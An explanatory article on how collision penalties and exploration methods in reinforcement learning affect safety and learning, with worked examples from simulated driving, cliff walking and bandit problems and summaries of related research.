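# Penalties and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks

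## How does an agent learn by trial and error, and what does a penalty change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting. After each action, it observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to discover by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers have trained programs this way to play board games, control robot arms and, mostly in simulators, drive cars.

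In a safety-critical task, an untrained agent will try some actions that can injure people or wreck the machine. The usual way to discourage these actions is a penalty, a negative reward that follows an unsafe event such as a collision. A penalty changes both which behaviour scores best in the end and what the agent tries while it is learning. Because an agent learns only from what it tries, a penalty meant to stop a driving agent from crashing can also affect whether the agent learns to drive at all.

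### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a simulated car has to travel from a car park to an address one minute away, and the agent driving it makes one decision per second. The state is the information the agent uses for each decision: the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to the vehicle ahead, perhaps a camera image. The actions are settings of the steering, throttle and brake. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA, and finds that states and actions vary widely. Some agents receive only four to six numbers, while others receive stacks of camera frames. Some choose from a handful of manoeuvres, while others set the steering angle continuously. The rewards also vary, though collision penalties are among the most frequent terms.

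A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. One trip from start to finish is an episode. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each second of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more.

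Suppose arrival earns 100 points, a collision incurs a penalty C of 100 points and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Arrival at the sixtieth step then adds 0.99⁵⁹ × 100, or about 55 points, to the return. A collision at the tenth step subtracts about 91, because it happens sooner and is discounted less. If a policy has a crash chance q of one in five, always at the tenth step, and otherwise arrives at the sixtieth, its expected return is 0.8 × 55 − 0.2 × 91, or roughly 26 points. A policy that always arrives at the sixtieth step has an expected return of about 55.

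The agent cannot do this sum, because it does not know the crash chance. It works instead with value estimates, which are running guesses at the return that will follow from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Many algorithms revise the guess after every single step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for what comes next − old estimate)

The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If α = 0.5 and the estimate for "accelerate with a stopped lorry ten metres ahead" starts at zero, one collision moves it to −50 and a second moves it to −75. The penalty can then also lower the estimates for the decisions that led to the collision, since each of them depends on the estimate for what comes next. How far back the penalty spreads depends on what the algorithm counts as "what comes next", and this choice has large consequences for safety.

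### How agents explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward tends to get stuck on an inferior one. A standard textbook experiment tested such a greedy agent on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each offering ten actions with unknown average rewards and 1,000 chances to choose. The agent earned about 1 point per choice, where the best possible was about 1.55, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its early tries of the best action happened to give low rewards, and it never tried that action again. A crash on an early attempt at a useful manoeuvre can lead an agent to abandon the manoeuvre in the same way.

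Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn from them. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the same experiment, an agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action sooner than one with ε = 0.01. However, the agent with ε = 0.1 could choose that action at most 91% of the time, because a tenth of its choices remained random. Designers often start with a high ε and lower it during training.

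Picking at random from a list suits an agent with a few discrete manoeuvres. For continuous steering, designers more often add noise to the action. Delavari and colleagues describe deep deterministic policy gradient, a widely used algorithm in which the noise at each step resembles the noise at the step before. A heavy car barely responds to a small turn of the wheel that is immediately reversed, so noise that persists for a while takes it to more new places. Other algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. This bonus competes with the rest of the reward. If collision penalties run to thousands of points and the entropy bonus to fractions of one, the bonus will do little to keep the agent trying an action that looks likely to cause a collision.

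There is also optimism about the untried. If every estimate starts at +5 when the true values lie around zero, whatever the agent tries turns out worse than its starting estimate, and the agent moves on to something else until it has sampled everything several times. A more refined version adds to each estimate a bonus that shrinks with use, and picks the action with the highest total:

estimate + c × √(ln t / N)

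N is the number of times the agent has taken the action, t is the number of choices so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. This is an efficient way to search when a bad try does little harm. But a car's untried actions include swerving into oncoming traffic, and a bonus for novelty makes the agent more likely to choose that swerve until it has tried it.

In their basic form, these methods do not account for how much harm a mistake would do. When an epsilon-greedy agent behind a stopped lorry explores at random, it is as likely to choose "full throttle" as "brake".

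### Three ways to express safety

The most common remedy in driving research is to include a penalty in the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest form, a fixed negative number for a collision and zero otherwise. Designers choose the number by hand, and its severity depends on the other rewards. A 100-point penalty is severe if arrival earns 10 points but trivial if it earns 10,000. A fixed penalty is also the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore multiply the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed, which makes it 67 times as large at speed 10 as at speed 1. Others penalise danger before any contact, for instance whenever the time to collision falls below a threshold.

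Whatever its form, the penalty is added to rewards for progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules, so the other terms can outweigh it. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. The agent loses points for every moment without progress. Suppose it loses 1 point per second of waiting and 100 points for a collision, which ends the episode. Without discounting, waiting more than 100 seconds scores worse than driving into the obstacle, so an agent that drives into it is maximising the reward its designers specified.

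Designers can instead measure the unsafe events separately, as a cost, and set a limit on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) defines as maximising return while the expected cumulative cost stays below a threshold:

maximise E[return], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If each collision counts as a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the policy may cause at most one collision per hundred trips on average, however much time a more reckless policy would save. The designer sets a maximum crash rate, which is easier to defend than a judgment about how many minutes saved would justify a crash. Many algorithms for such problems still use a penalty, because they raise and lower a weight on the cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The limit also applies only to the average, so it does not rule out a collision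 on any given trip. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that policies trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions, and concludes that a machine also needs protection when it acts.

That protection is a hard ban. A mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's list, or a safety filter, also called a shield, replaces an unsafe action before it reaches the motors. The agent still explores, but only among the actions that remain. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) reports on a quadcopter agent that could choose only among controller settings designed to keep the craft within safe limits. With 10% of its choices made at random, the agent scored an average of −1,914 and switched settings 206 times. At 30% the figures were −2,143 and 515, and with entirely random choices they were −2,353 and 987. Flying got worse and jerkier as randomness rose, but the craft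 stayed within its limits throughout because every available setting was safe. A hard ban requires somebody to know enough about the machine to say which actions are safe before the agent has learned anything. That is feasible for a quadcopter near hover but much harder for a car among pedestrians.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasonably groups limits and bans together as tools for applications where safety is "a design requirement rather than an optional penalty". But a limit on average cost and a ban on single actions provide different guarantees, and the difference is greatest during training.

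### Safe once trained, or safe while training

An agent can behave unsafely during training and still end up with a safe policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that many methods commit significant safety violations while they learn, particularly when they explore new states or actions, and that for a car these violations can mean collisions. An agent whose final policy meets a limit of one crash per hundred trips may have crashed thousands of times during training. In a simulator, those crashes use only computing time, but on a public road they do real damage that a safe final policy does not undo. An agent can also train safely without learning to drive, for example if its car never leaves the car park.

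Cliff walking, a small textbook problem, shows that an agent can have one kind of safety without the other. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. It starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent explores with ε = 0.1. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

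Q-learning and SARSA, two classic algorithms, learn different routes in this problem even when their rewards and exploration are the same. Q-learning learns the short route along the edge but keeps falling off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per episode during training.

The cause is the term "estimate for what comes next". Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available in the next state. On an edge square the best action is to keep walking, so Q-learning rates the edge as though the agent would always do that. SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. (It is named for the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.) On an edge square the agent acts at random one time in ten, and one random action in four is a step down, so one move in forty is a fall. Over ten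 such squares the chance of at least one fall is about 22%. SARSA's estimates include that risk, and the expected loss of more than 20 points is much larger than the loss from a four-step detour.

A larger penalty would therefore not stop Q-learning from falling. The penalty directly lowers only the estimate for stepping down, and once that estimate is worse than the alternatives, it no longer affects how Q-learning rates the edge. Even with a penalty of a million points, its preferred route would still follow the edge, and random steps would still carry it over. The larger penalty would, however, strengthen SARSA's preference for a route farther from the edge.

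The better algorithm depends on whether falls matter. If the designer switches off the random actions after training, the Q-learning agent takes the 13-step route without falling, while the SARSA agent still takes its detour. If the designer instead lowers ε gradually towards zero, both agents settle on the short route. Q-learning is therefore better for a simulated cliff, but SARSA is better for a real robot that must keep exploring beside a real drop.

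Even SARSA has to fall off the cliff to learn to avoid it. Its table of estimates starts with no information about the cliff, and because each square has its own entry, a fall from one square leaves the estimates for stepping off its neighbours unchanged. The penalty has no effect until the agent does what the penalty is meant to prevent. On a grid the agent can fall as often as it needs to, but a car or a walking robot may be wrecked the first time it fails. In such tasks, the agent needs practice to become competent, but the practice itself is dangerous.

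## Why can a large penalty stop an agent from learning the task?

Early in training, an agent that crashes often can score better by standing still than by driving. If the penalty is large enough, the agent settles on an idle policy, which avoids penalties by not attempting the task, and it misses the practice it needs to drive better. Two groups that train simulated cars warn of this problem. In *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) warn that if the penalty for leaving the lane is excessive, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) put a heavy weight on collisions and warn that too little weight on maintaining speed can leave the vehicle immobile. Both groups offer this as advice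 on setting rewards, not as a measured result.

### Driving or waiting

Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between driving a trip and waiting. A completed trip earns 1 point, waiting earns 0, and a crash costs C. If the crash chance is q, the expected value of driving is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × C = 1 − q(1 + C)

Driving is therefore better than waiting only if q is below 1/(1 + C). A novice that crashes on half its trips earns 0.25 points per trip on average when C = 0.5, so it does better to drive. If C is 10, it loses 4.5 points per trip on average and does better to wait.

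Now let practice lower the crash chance by 1% per trip, so that after n trips q = 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Penalty C | Driving pays if q is below | Value of driving to a novice | Trips before driving pays | Expected crashes on those trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −4.5 | about 170 | about 41 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −49.5 | about 390 | about 49 |

With C = 10, the agent prefers waiting to driving until it has made about 170 trips, so it makes those trips only by exploring. If it picks an action at random 5% of the time, and both actions are equally likely, it drives on 2.5% of its decisions. At that rate, 170 trips take about 6,800 decisions.

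If exploration fades during training, the wait can become so long that the agent never learns to drive in practice. Suppose the exploration rate falls as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far. The agent never stops exploring entirely, but it drives with probability 1/(2t), so its expected number of trips grows only as half the natural logarithm of t. After a billion decisions, it has made about 11 trips on average. To reach an expected 170 trips, it would need roughly 10¹⁴⁷ decisions.

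The penalty stalls learning only if exploration fades before the agent becomes competent, so lowering the exploration rate more slowly avoids the problem. Makantasis and colleagues started with entirely random actions and lowered the exploration rate towards 1% over hundreds of thousands of training steps. In the trip example, an agent that starts out choosing at random drives half the time, so it makes its 170 trips in about 340 decisions, however large the penalty is.

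The expected number of crashes over the 170 trips is 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁶⁹), or about 41, regardless of C. With C = 0.5, the agent has these crashes in its first 170 decisions. With C = 10, it spends only 2.5% of its decisions driving, so the same crashes are spread over 6,800 decisions. Here the larger penalty delays the crashes but does not prevent them. The agent whose exploration fades as 1/t avoids most of them, with about five crashes in a billion decisions, but only because it hardly ever drives.

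The example assumes that the car survives every crash and that skill depends only on the number of trips, whereas a real agent learns to brake partly from the penalty. It also assumes that the agent's value estimate keeps up with the falling chance of a crash. If the agent instead valued driving by the plain average of all its past trips, its early crashes would lower that average for longer, and driving would look worthwhile only after about 548 trips. Since the agent drives in only 2.5% of its decisions, that would take nearly 22,000 decisions. Finally, the example assumes that the agent chooses once per trip. An agent that chose once per second would have to go against its own preference many times in a row to complete even a short trip, so in this respect the example understates the difficulty.

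### Four causes of an idle policy

A car may stay idle for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. At the agent's current skill level, driving may in fact earn a lower return than staying idle. Driving may instead earn more, but the agent has stopped driving and so collects no data to correct its estimate. A neural network may have lowered its value estimates for safe situations because they resemble crashes. Or rare, large penalties may make the learning updates too noisy for the agent to estimate the value of driving accurately.

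Before looking for any of these, a designer should check that the reward function gives positive reward for driving. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a comparison agent that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and training it with proximal policy optimisation left it at near-zero speed. Driving has a value of −qC under that reward, so even an expert driver cannot score higher than a parked car, and a smaller penalty would not help.

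### When the agent is right that it cannot yet drive

The novice's estimate of −4.5 in the trip example is correct. To check whether a real agent's low estimate is also correct, a designer can switch off learning, make the current policy drive several hundred trips in a simulator, and compare its average return with the return from waiting. If driving does score worse, more accurate estimates will not get the car moving.

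Waiting can still be a mistake in the long run. With C = 10, the first 170 trips lose about 280 points, and later trips make up the loss by about trip 548. An agent with 300 decisions left should therefore wait, while one with 10,000 should start driving immediately. But the agent cannot work this out from its experience, because it does not yet know how much practice will help.

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines the improving version as one in which an option's reward depends on how many times the learner has picked it, not on how much time has passed. Driving in the trip example is such an option, and each trip improves it by less than the one before.

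The best plan in such a problem, given full knowledge of the future, is to pick one option and stay with it. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, prove that no learner without that knowledge can reliably come close, even when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and improve with diminishing returns. For any learner and any number of decisions T, there is a two-option problem in which the learner falls short of the best plan by at least about T/64 points, so it loses a fixed fraction of the available reward however long it runs.

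Their related proof, which covers options that can improve in any pattern, explains why. They construct two problems that look identical until the learner has tried the worse-looking option many times, after which that option becomes the best in only one of them. The learner can't tell in advance which problem it faces, so it risks a heavy loss whether it keeps trying the option or gives up. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) therefore guarantees only that its algorithm collects at least a certain share of the best possible total, and that share shrinks as the number of options grows.

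These are worst cases, and the designer of a driving agent, unlike the bandit learner, knows that practice usually helps. The remedy is to set rewards so that the agent gains from practicing early. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give 100 points for a completed route and subtract only 1 for a collision. They keep the penalty small so that an agent early in training does not lose by starting to drive. In the units of the trip example, C is 0.01, and a novice gains on average by driving if it completes more than about one trip in a hundred. A collision also ends the episode, so the agent loses whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route.

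Designers can also penalize waiting. The simulator *SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts 0.05 points at every step on which a car moves slower than 1 metre per second, and 6 for a collision, so 120 slow steps lose as many points as one crash. If each wait loses w points in the trip example, driving scores better on average than waiting when q is below (1 + w)/(1 + C). With C = 10, the designer would have to subtract more than 4.5 points for each wait to get the novice driving. A penalty that large brings back the danger that Abouelazm and colleagues described, in which a blocked car drives into the obstacle because waiting would lose more points. Designers can avoid such a large waiting penalty by starting with easier tasks or by raising the crash penalty as the agent improves.

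### When the agent stops trying what hurt it

Now suppose the agent has practised until q is 5%. With C = 10, driving is worth 0.45 points, so the agent should drive. But if its estimate is 0.45 and its step size is 0.1, a single crash lowers the estimate to about −0.6, and the agent goes back to waiting. Five successful trips in a row would bring the estimate above zero again. If the agent now drives only when it explores, on 2.5% of decisions, those trips take about 200 decisions, and an agent that no longer explores will never make them.

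An overestimate, unlike an underestimate, tends to correct itself. If a lucky run makes driving look better than it is, the agent keeps driving and soon has a crash that lowers the estimate. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect and showed that it biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options. The name comes from Mark Twain's story, retold in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), of a cat that jumps on a hot stove and never again jumps on any stove, hot or cold.

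The learner does not have to avoid the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero. The learner tries it k times, then h more times if the average so far is positive and l more times if it is negative. If h is larger than l, a good start gets diluted by many later tries, while a bad start keeps most of its weight. For normally distributed payoffs with standard deviation σ, the learner's final average is too low by

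σ × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

If an agent tries an action twice, then tries it either ten more times or once more depending on the first two results, its final estimate of the action's value is too low on average, by 0.141 when σ is 1 and by 0.705 when σ is 5.

The error in the formula grows in proportion to σ, which may be why large penalties make the effect worse. In the trip example, the standard deviation of a trip's payoff is (1 + C) × √(q(1 − q)). For the novice, it is 0.75 when C is 0.5 and 5.5 when C is 10. Trip payoffs are not normally distributed, so the formula's exact values do not apply, but Denrell proves that the error has the same direction for any distribution, as long as better early results lead to more later tries. The error disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

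People may show the same bias. Fujikawa had 42 students each choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students pressed the better button only 48% of the time, and three pressed it exactly once. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, participants chose it 63% of the time, so the strength of the effect is uncertain. Dislike of risk could also explain some of these choices.

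A similar problem can arise in deep reinforcement learning without any crash penalty. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) examines soft actor-critic and TD3, two algorithms for continuous control. Both train two networks to estimate the value of an action and use the lower estimate, because value estimates otherwise tend to be too high. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the policy narrows around it and rarely samples the actions that would reveal the mistake. An entropy bonus reduces this problem but does not solve it.

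Their algorithm therefore explores using a higher estimate, which is the two networks' average plus a multiple of their disagreement. It still trains the policy on the cautious estimate, and it keeps exploratory actions close to that policy, partly to avoid catastrophic ones. It learned a difficult simulated humanoid task more efficiently than the earlier algorithms. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) presents a method that lets the designer adjust the amount of optimism.

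To test for the hot stove effect, the designer again makes the current policy drive with learning switched off. If driving scores better than waiting but the agent estimates otherwise, the agent needs more tries at driving. The designer can keep exploration above a fixed minimum, add optimism, or run some of the trips the agent declined in the simulator.

Smaller learning steps also help. With a step size of 0.01, the crash in the example lowers the estimate only from 0.45 to about 0.35, and the agent keeps driving. However, Denrell and March point out that slower learning makes a learner persist longer with options that really are bad. It also makes the estimate lag behind the agent's performance as the agent improves, so crashes on its first trips keep the estimate low for longer.

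A learner can also misjudge an option because its payoffs start low and improve with practice. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, compare options that have the same expected value but whose payoffs either start high and decline or start low and improve with practice. Even a rational learner that plans ahead and explores optimally comes to prefer the options that start high. Driving has low payoffs at first, so a better exploration method may reduce the bias against it without removing it.

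### When a neural network confuses safe states with dangerous ones

A neural network, unlike the table in the cliff-walking problem, computes all its estimates from the same weights, so an update after a crash also changes the estimates for states similar to the one where the agent crashed.

Suppose the agent's camera shows a lorry ten metres ahead. Accelerating causes a collision if the lorry is parked but may be safe if it is pulling away, and a single image can look almost the same in both cases. If an update lowers the value of accelerating behind the parked lorry by 50 points, and 90% of the change carries over to the moving lorry, the value of accelerating behind it drops by 45. With very large penalties, even a slight resemblance matters. If only 1% of a 1,000-point reduction carries over, the 10-point drop still outweighs a 1-point reward for completing the trip.

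*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that neural networks tend to learn functions that change smoothly between similar observations, which may not match how the environment behaves. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) finds in a toy problem that a network fails to capture sharp changes in the true values, and proposes a network design that gives more control over how estimates spread between states. Both papers study value learning in general. They make it plausible that crashes could lower the value estimates for safe driving, but they are not direct evidence that this causes idle policies.

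Networks can also make the opposite mistake and forget a danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) found that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of Q-learning's table, kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they trained. Its remedy is a separate model that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. This model trains on stored examples of both dangerous and safe states, so its training data still includes old dangers after the agent starts avoiding them.

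Gao and colleagues likewise store examples of collisions and lane departures separately from ordinary driving. They increase the share of these examples in training as the car succeeds more often, but cap it at half to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. On random roads, separate storage raised the success rate from about 65% to 80% and cut the collision rate from 26% to 14%. Incomplete drives stayed at 1% or below, so the extra crash examples did not make this car idle.

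A designer can check whether the network undervalues safe states that resemble past crashes by comparing its estimates with actual returns, both in those states and in safe states that don't resemble crashes. If the estimates are too low mainly in the states that resemble crashes, the network needs more safe examples of that kind, or inputs that distinguish them from dangerous states, such as the lorry's speed. More exploration helps only if it produces those examples. A smaller penalty reduces the error, but the network still doesn't distinguish the safe states from the dangerous ones they resemble.

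### When rare penalties make learning noisy

A competent agent seldom crashes, so a penalty must be large to affect its expected return. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) analyzes an accident with probability p and penalty r, when all other returns lie between −1 and 1. To keep the accident probability as low as p, the designer must make r much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return is then about p × r², which is larger than r. If the target is one accident in a billion trips, the penalty must be far more than a billion points, and the agent needs a billion trips on average to experience one accident.

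A less extreme version of the trip example shows how this affects learning. Suppose q is one in a thousand and C is 500, so that driving is worth about 0.5 points. The agent updates its policy after every 100 trips. About 90% of these batches contain no crash and have an average return of exactly 1. A batch with one crash has an average of about −4, so no batch average is close to the true value of 0.5. The agent would need to average the returns from about 4,000 trips to bring the typical error down to 0.25.

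Noise of this kind can make an agent take too many risks for a while and then suddenly too few. A simple policy-gradient method changes the probabilities of actions according to the returns that followed them, so after a crash it makes every action on that trip less likely, including setting off. If the agent ends up parked, all its returns are zero, and it has no data that would raise the probability of driving again. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the general problem: as dangerous events become rarer, the useful signal in each update shrinks relative to the noise, and the amount of data needed often grows dramatically.

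If noise is the cause, training runs that differ only in their random seed should give very different results, with some agents driving and others idle. Using more trips per update should also make the runs more similar. A designer can then collect larger batches, or simulate more near-accidents and correct for how often they really occur.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* instead removes the safety requirement from the reward. The learned policy chooses goals such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn then turns these goals into a path that satisfies hard safety constraints. The reward no longer needs an enormous penalty for accidents, because the planner is designed to prevent them.

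Larger batches can also make an idle policy more likely. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with a popular reward that sums terms for speed, position and orientation. When they raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 samples, the driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not drive, because standing still in the right position and orientation already earned much of the reward. The researchers suggest that larger batches smooth the updates, which makes it easier for the policy to get stuck. With their own reward, based on the share of the route completed, the same increase in batch size raised the score from 21 to 38.

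## How large must a penalty be?

A penalty can be large enough that the highest-scoring policy never fails, or large enough that taking more crash risk than people would accept lowers the expected reward. A modest penalty is often enough for the first when the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Matching the risk that people accept on real roads usually takes a far larger penalty.

### When the best policy is safe

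Suppose a fall in cliff walking ends the episode instead of returning the agent to the start. The shortest route to the goal loses 13 points. If a fall loses only 10, the highest-scoring policy is to step off the cliff immediately. If a fall loses more than 13, the highest-scoring policy is to take the shortest route to the goal, whether the penalty is 14 or a million.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a threshold like this exists for a wide class of deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The theorem covers failure states, which the agent must never enter, and also the states that inevitably lead to them. A car 5 metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not crashed yet, but no action can stop it in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. States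 outside it are irrecoverable, and a safe policy is one that keeps the agent inside it.

The proof compares the agent's value inside and outside the kernel. From an irrecoverable state, the agent must fail within some maximum time and incur the penalty, so raising the penalty lowers the value of every such state without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent can avoid the penalty, so its value is at least the return of the best safe policy, however large the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying. Raising it further lowers only the values of states that the best policy never visits, so the policy does not change.

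The theorem requires a limit on how long an agent can postpone an unavoidable failure. Without that limit, the agent could delay the failure until discounting had shrunk any fixed penalty to almost nothing.

The threshold depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that can fire a small thruster towards or away from the planet, and that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the agent earns 1 point for resting at the target altitude and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough, because only a satellite that survives can keep collecting points. If it earns the point whenever it is near the target altitude, at any speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because the satellite can collect points while passing through too fast to avoid failure. When the reward instead subtracts points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be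 at least 136, because staying safe can mean losing points. These numbers also depend on the discount factor of 0.6 per one-second step, which makes the agent short-sighted.

Driving rewards often have both features. They reward speed even when the car can no longer stop in time, and they penalize waiting even when the car is safe. Waiting penalties can get an untrained agent to start driving, but they also mean that the crash penalty must be larger for the best policy to be safe.

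### How delay raises the threshold

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a simple formula for a sufficient penalty. In their setup, the agent loses C points at every step after a failure, forever. Let H be the maximum number of steps between an unsafe action and the failure it leads to, and let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max. They compare the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one.

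At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps after the unsafe action and then loses C at every step. Its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A designer can instead apply a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. This has the same discounted value as a penalty of C at every step from then on. The table gives the thresholds for rewards between 0 and 1.

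| Longest delay H | Penalty per step, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 | 10 |
| 40 steps | 0.49 | 49 | 41 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 | 105 |
| 1,000 steps | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million | about 1,700 |

The delay matters so much because discounting multiplies a penalty that arrives H steps later by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away has about 1/23,000 of its full weight.

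For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the delay is at most the time the car needs to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, stops in four seconds. If the agent makes ten decisions per second, H is 40, and a single penalty of just over 49 points is enough. This equals the maximum reward for about five seconds of driving.

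Penalising the agent for waiting also raises the penalty that the formula requires. If H is 100 and the lowest reward is −1 instead of 0, the required penalty per step rises from 1.73 to 4.46. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that safe behaviour earns the lowest possible reward and that unsafe behaviour earns the highest until the moment of failure. If safe driving earns nearly as much as reckless driving, a smaller penalty is enough.

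A longer time horizon does not always lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues analyse a deliberately badly designed reward for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second as it walks to the far end, which takes up to five seconds. If it steps off the ledge, it gains 1 point per second as it falls and breaks on the floor after one second. Their formula gives a threshold of about 59 points for a time horizon of 0.2 seconds, because the robot heavily discounts the penalty for the impact. The threshold falls to about 4.2 at 1.5 seconds, then rises towards 6 for very long horizons, because the robot counts all 5 points lost on the walk as well as the point gained by falling.

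Thomas and colleagues used their formula to train simulated walking robots. Their agent learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates ten steps ahead and receives the penalty for predicted failures such as falling over. It recalculates C during training from the smallest and largest rewards it has seen. The agents earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than several other algorithms. In theory, the agent should use the worst of its model's predictions, but the researchers found that averaging the predictions worked better, probably because the worst case was too pessimistic and harmed exploration.

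Other researchers have tried to avoid depending on a distant penalty. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) notes that discounting shrinks a fixed penalty, which makes the values of safe and irrecoverable states harder to tell apart. It trains a separate safety estimate with a reward that grows with distance from danger, and ends the episode with −1 at a failure. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument of Thomas and colleagues to agents that learn only from recorded data. It pushes the estimated values of unsafe actions, and of actions the data do not cover, below a threshold.

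### When actions have uncertain results

Real machines can fail unpredictably, but an agent may be able to make failure less likely. The required penalty then depends on how much the agent's choices change the probability of failure.

The less likely an accident is, the larger the penalty needed to make a robot take a detour to avoid it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger, and C points if it falls. One route takes 10 steps and passes a staircase, where the robot has a 10% chance of falling on the last step. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. Without discounting, the short route scores −10 − 0.1C on average and the detour scores −20, so the detour scores higher only if C is above 100. If the chance of falling is 1%, C has to be above 1,000.

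*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the chance of ending in an unsafe state, for every set of task rewards within given limits. That minimum chance may still be above zero.

They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D measures how long the agent can take to reach an end state. The controllability, written κ here, measures how much its choices can change the chance that this end state is a safe one. If ordinary rewards range from r_min, which is zero or negative, to r_max, which is zero or positive, a more dangerous policy can gain at most about (r_max − r_min) × D by taking the risk. If it also raises the chance of failure by at least κ, the penalty outweighs the gain when

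C > (r_max − r_min) × D/κ

In the staircase example, rewards lie between −1 and 0. If the longest trip takes 20 steps and κ is 0.1, the formula gives a penalty of 200, twice what the robot needs. A particular task may need much less than the Minmax penalty, or none. If the safe route were also the shortest, for example, the robot would take it without a penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with a chain walk, a small problem in which the agent moves along a row of states. If the penalty is too small, the best policy may fail more often than it has to, and if it is too large, the agent may take longer to learn. A designer would therefore like to use the Minmax penalty itself, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

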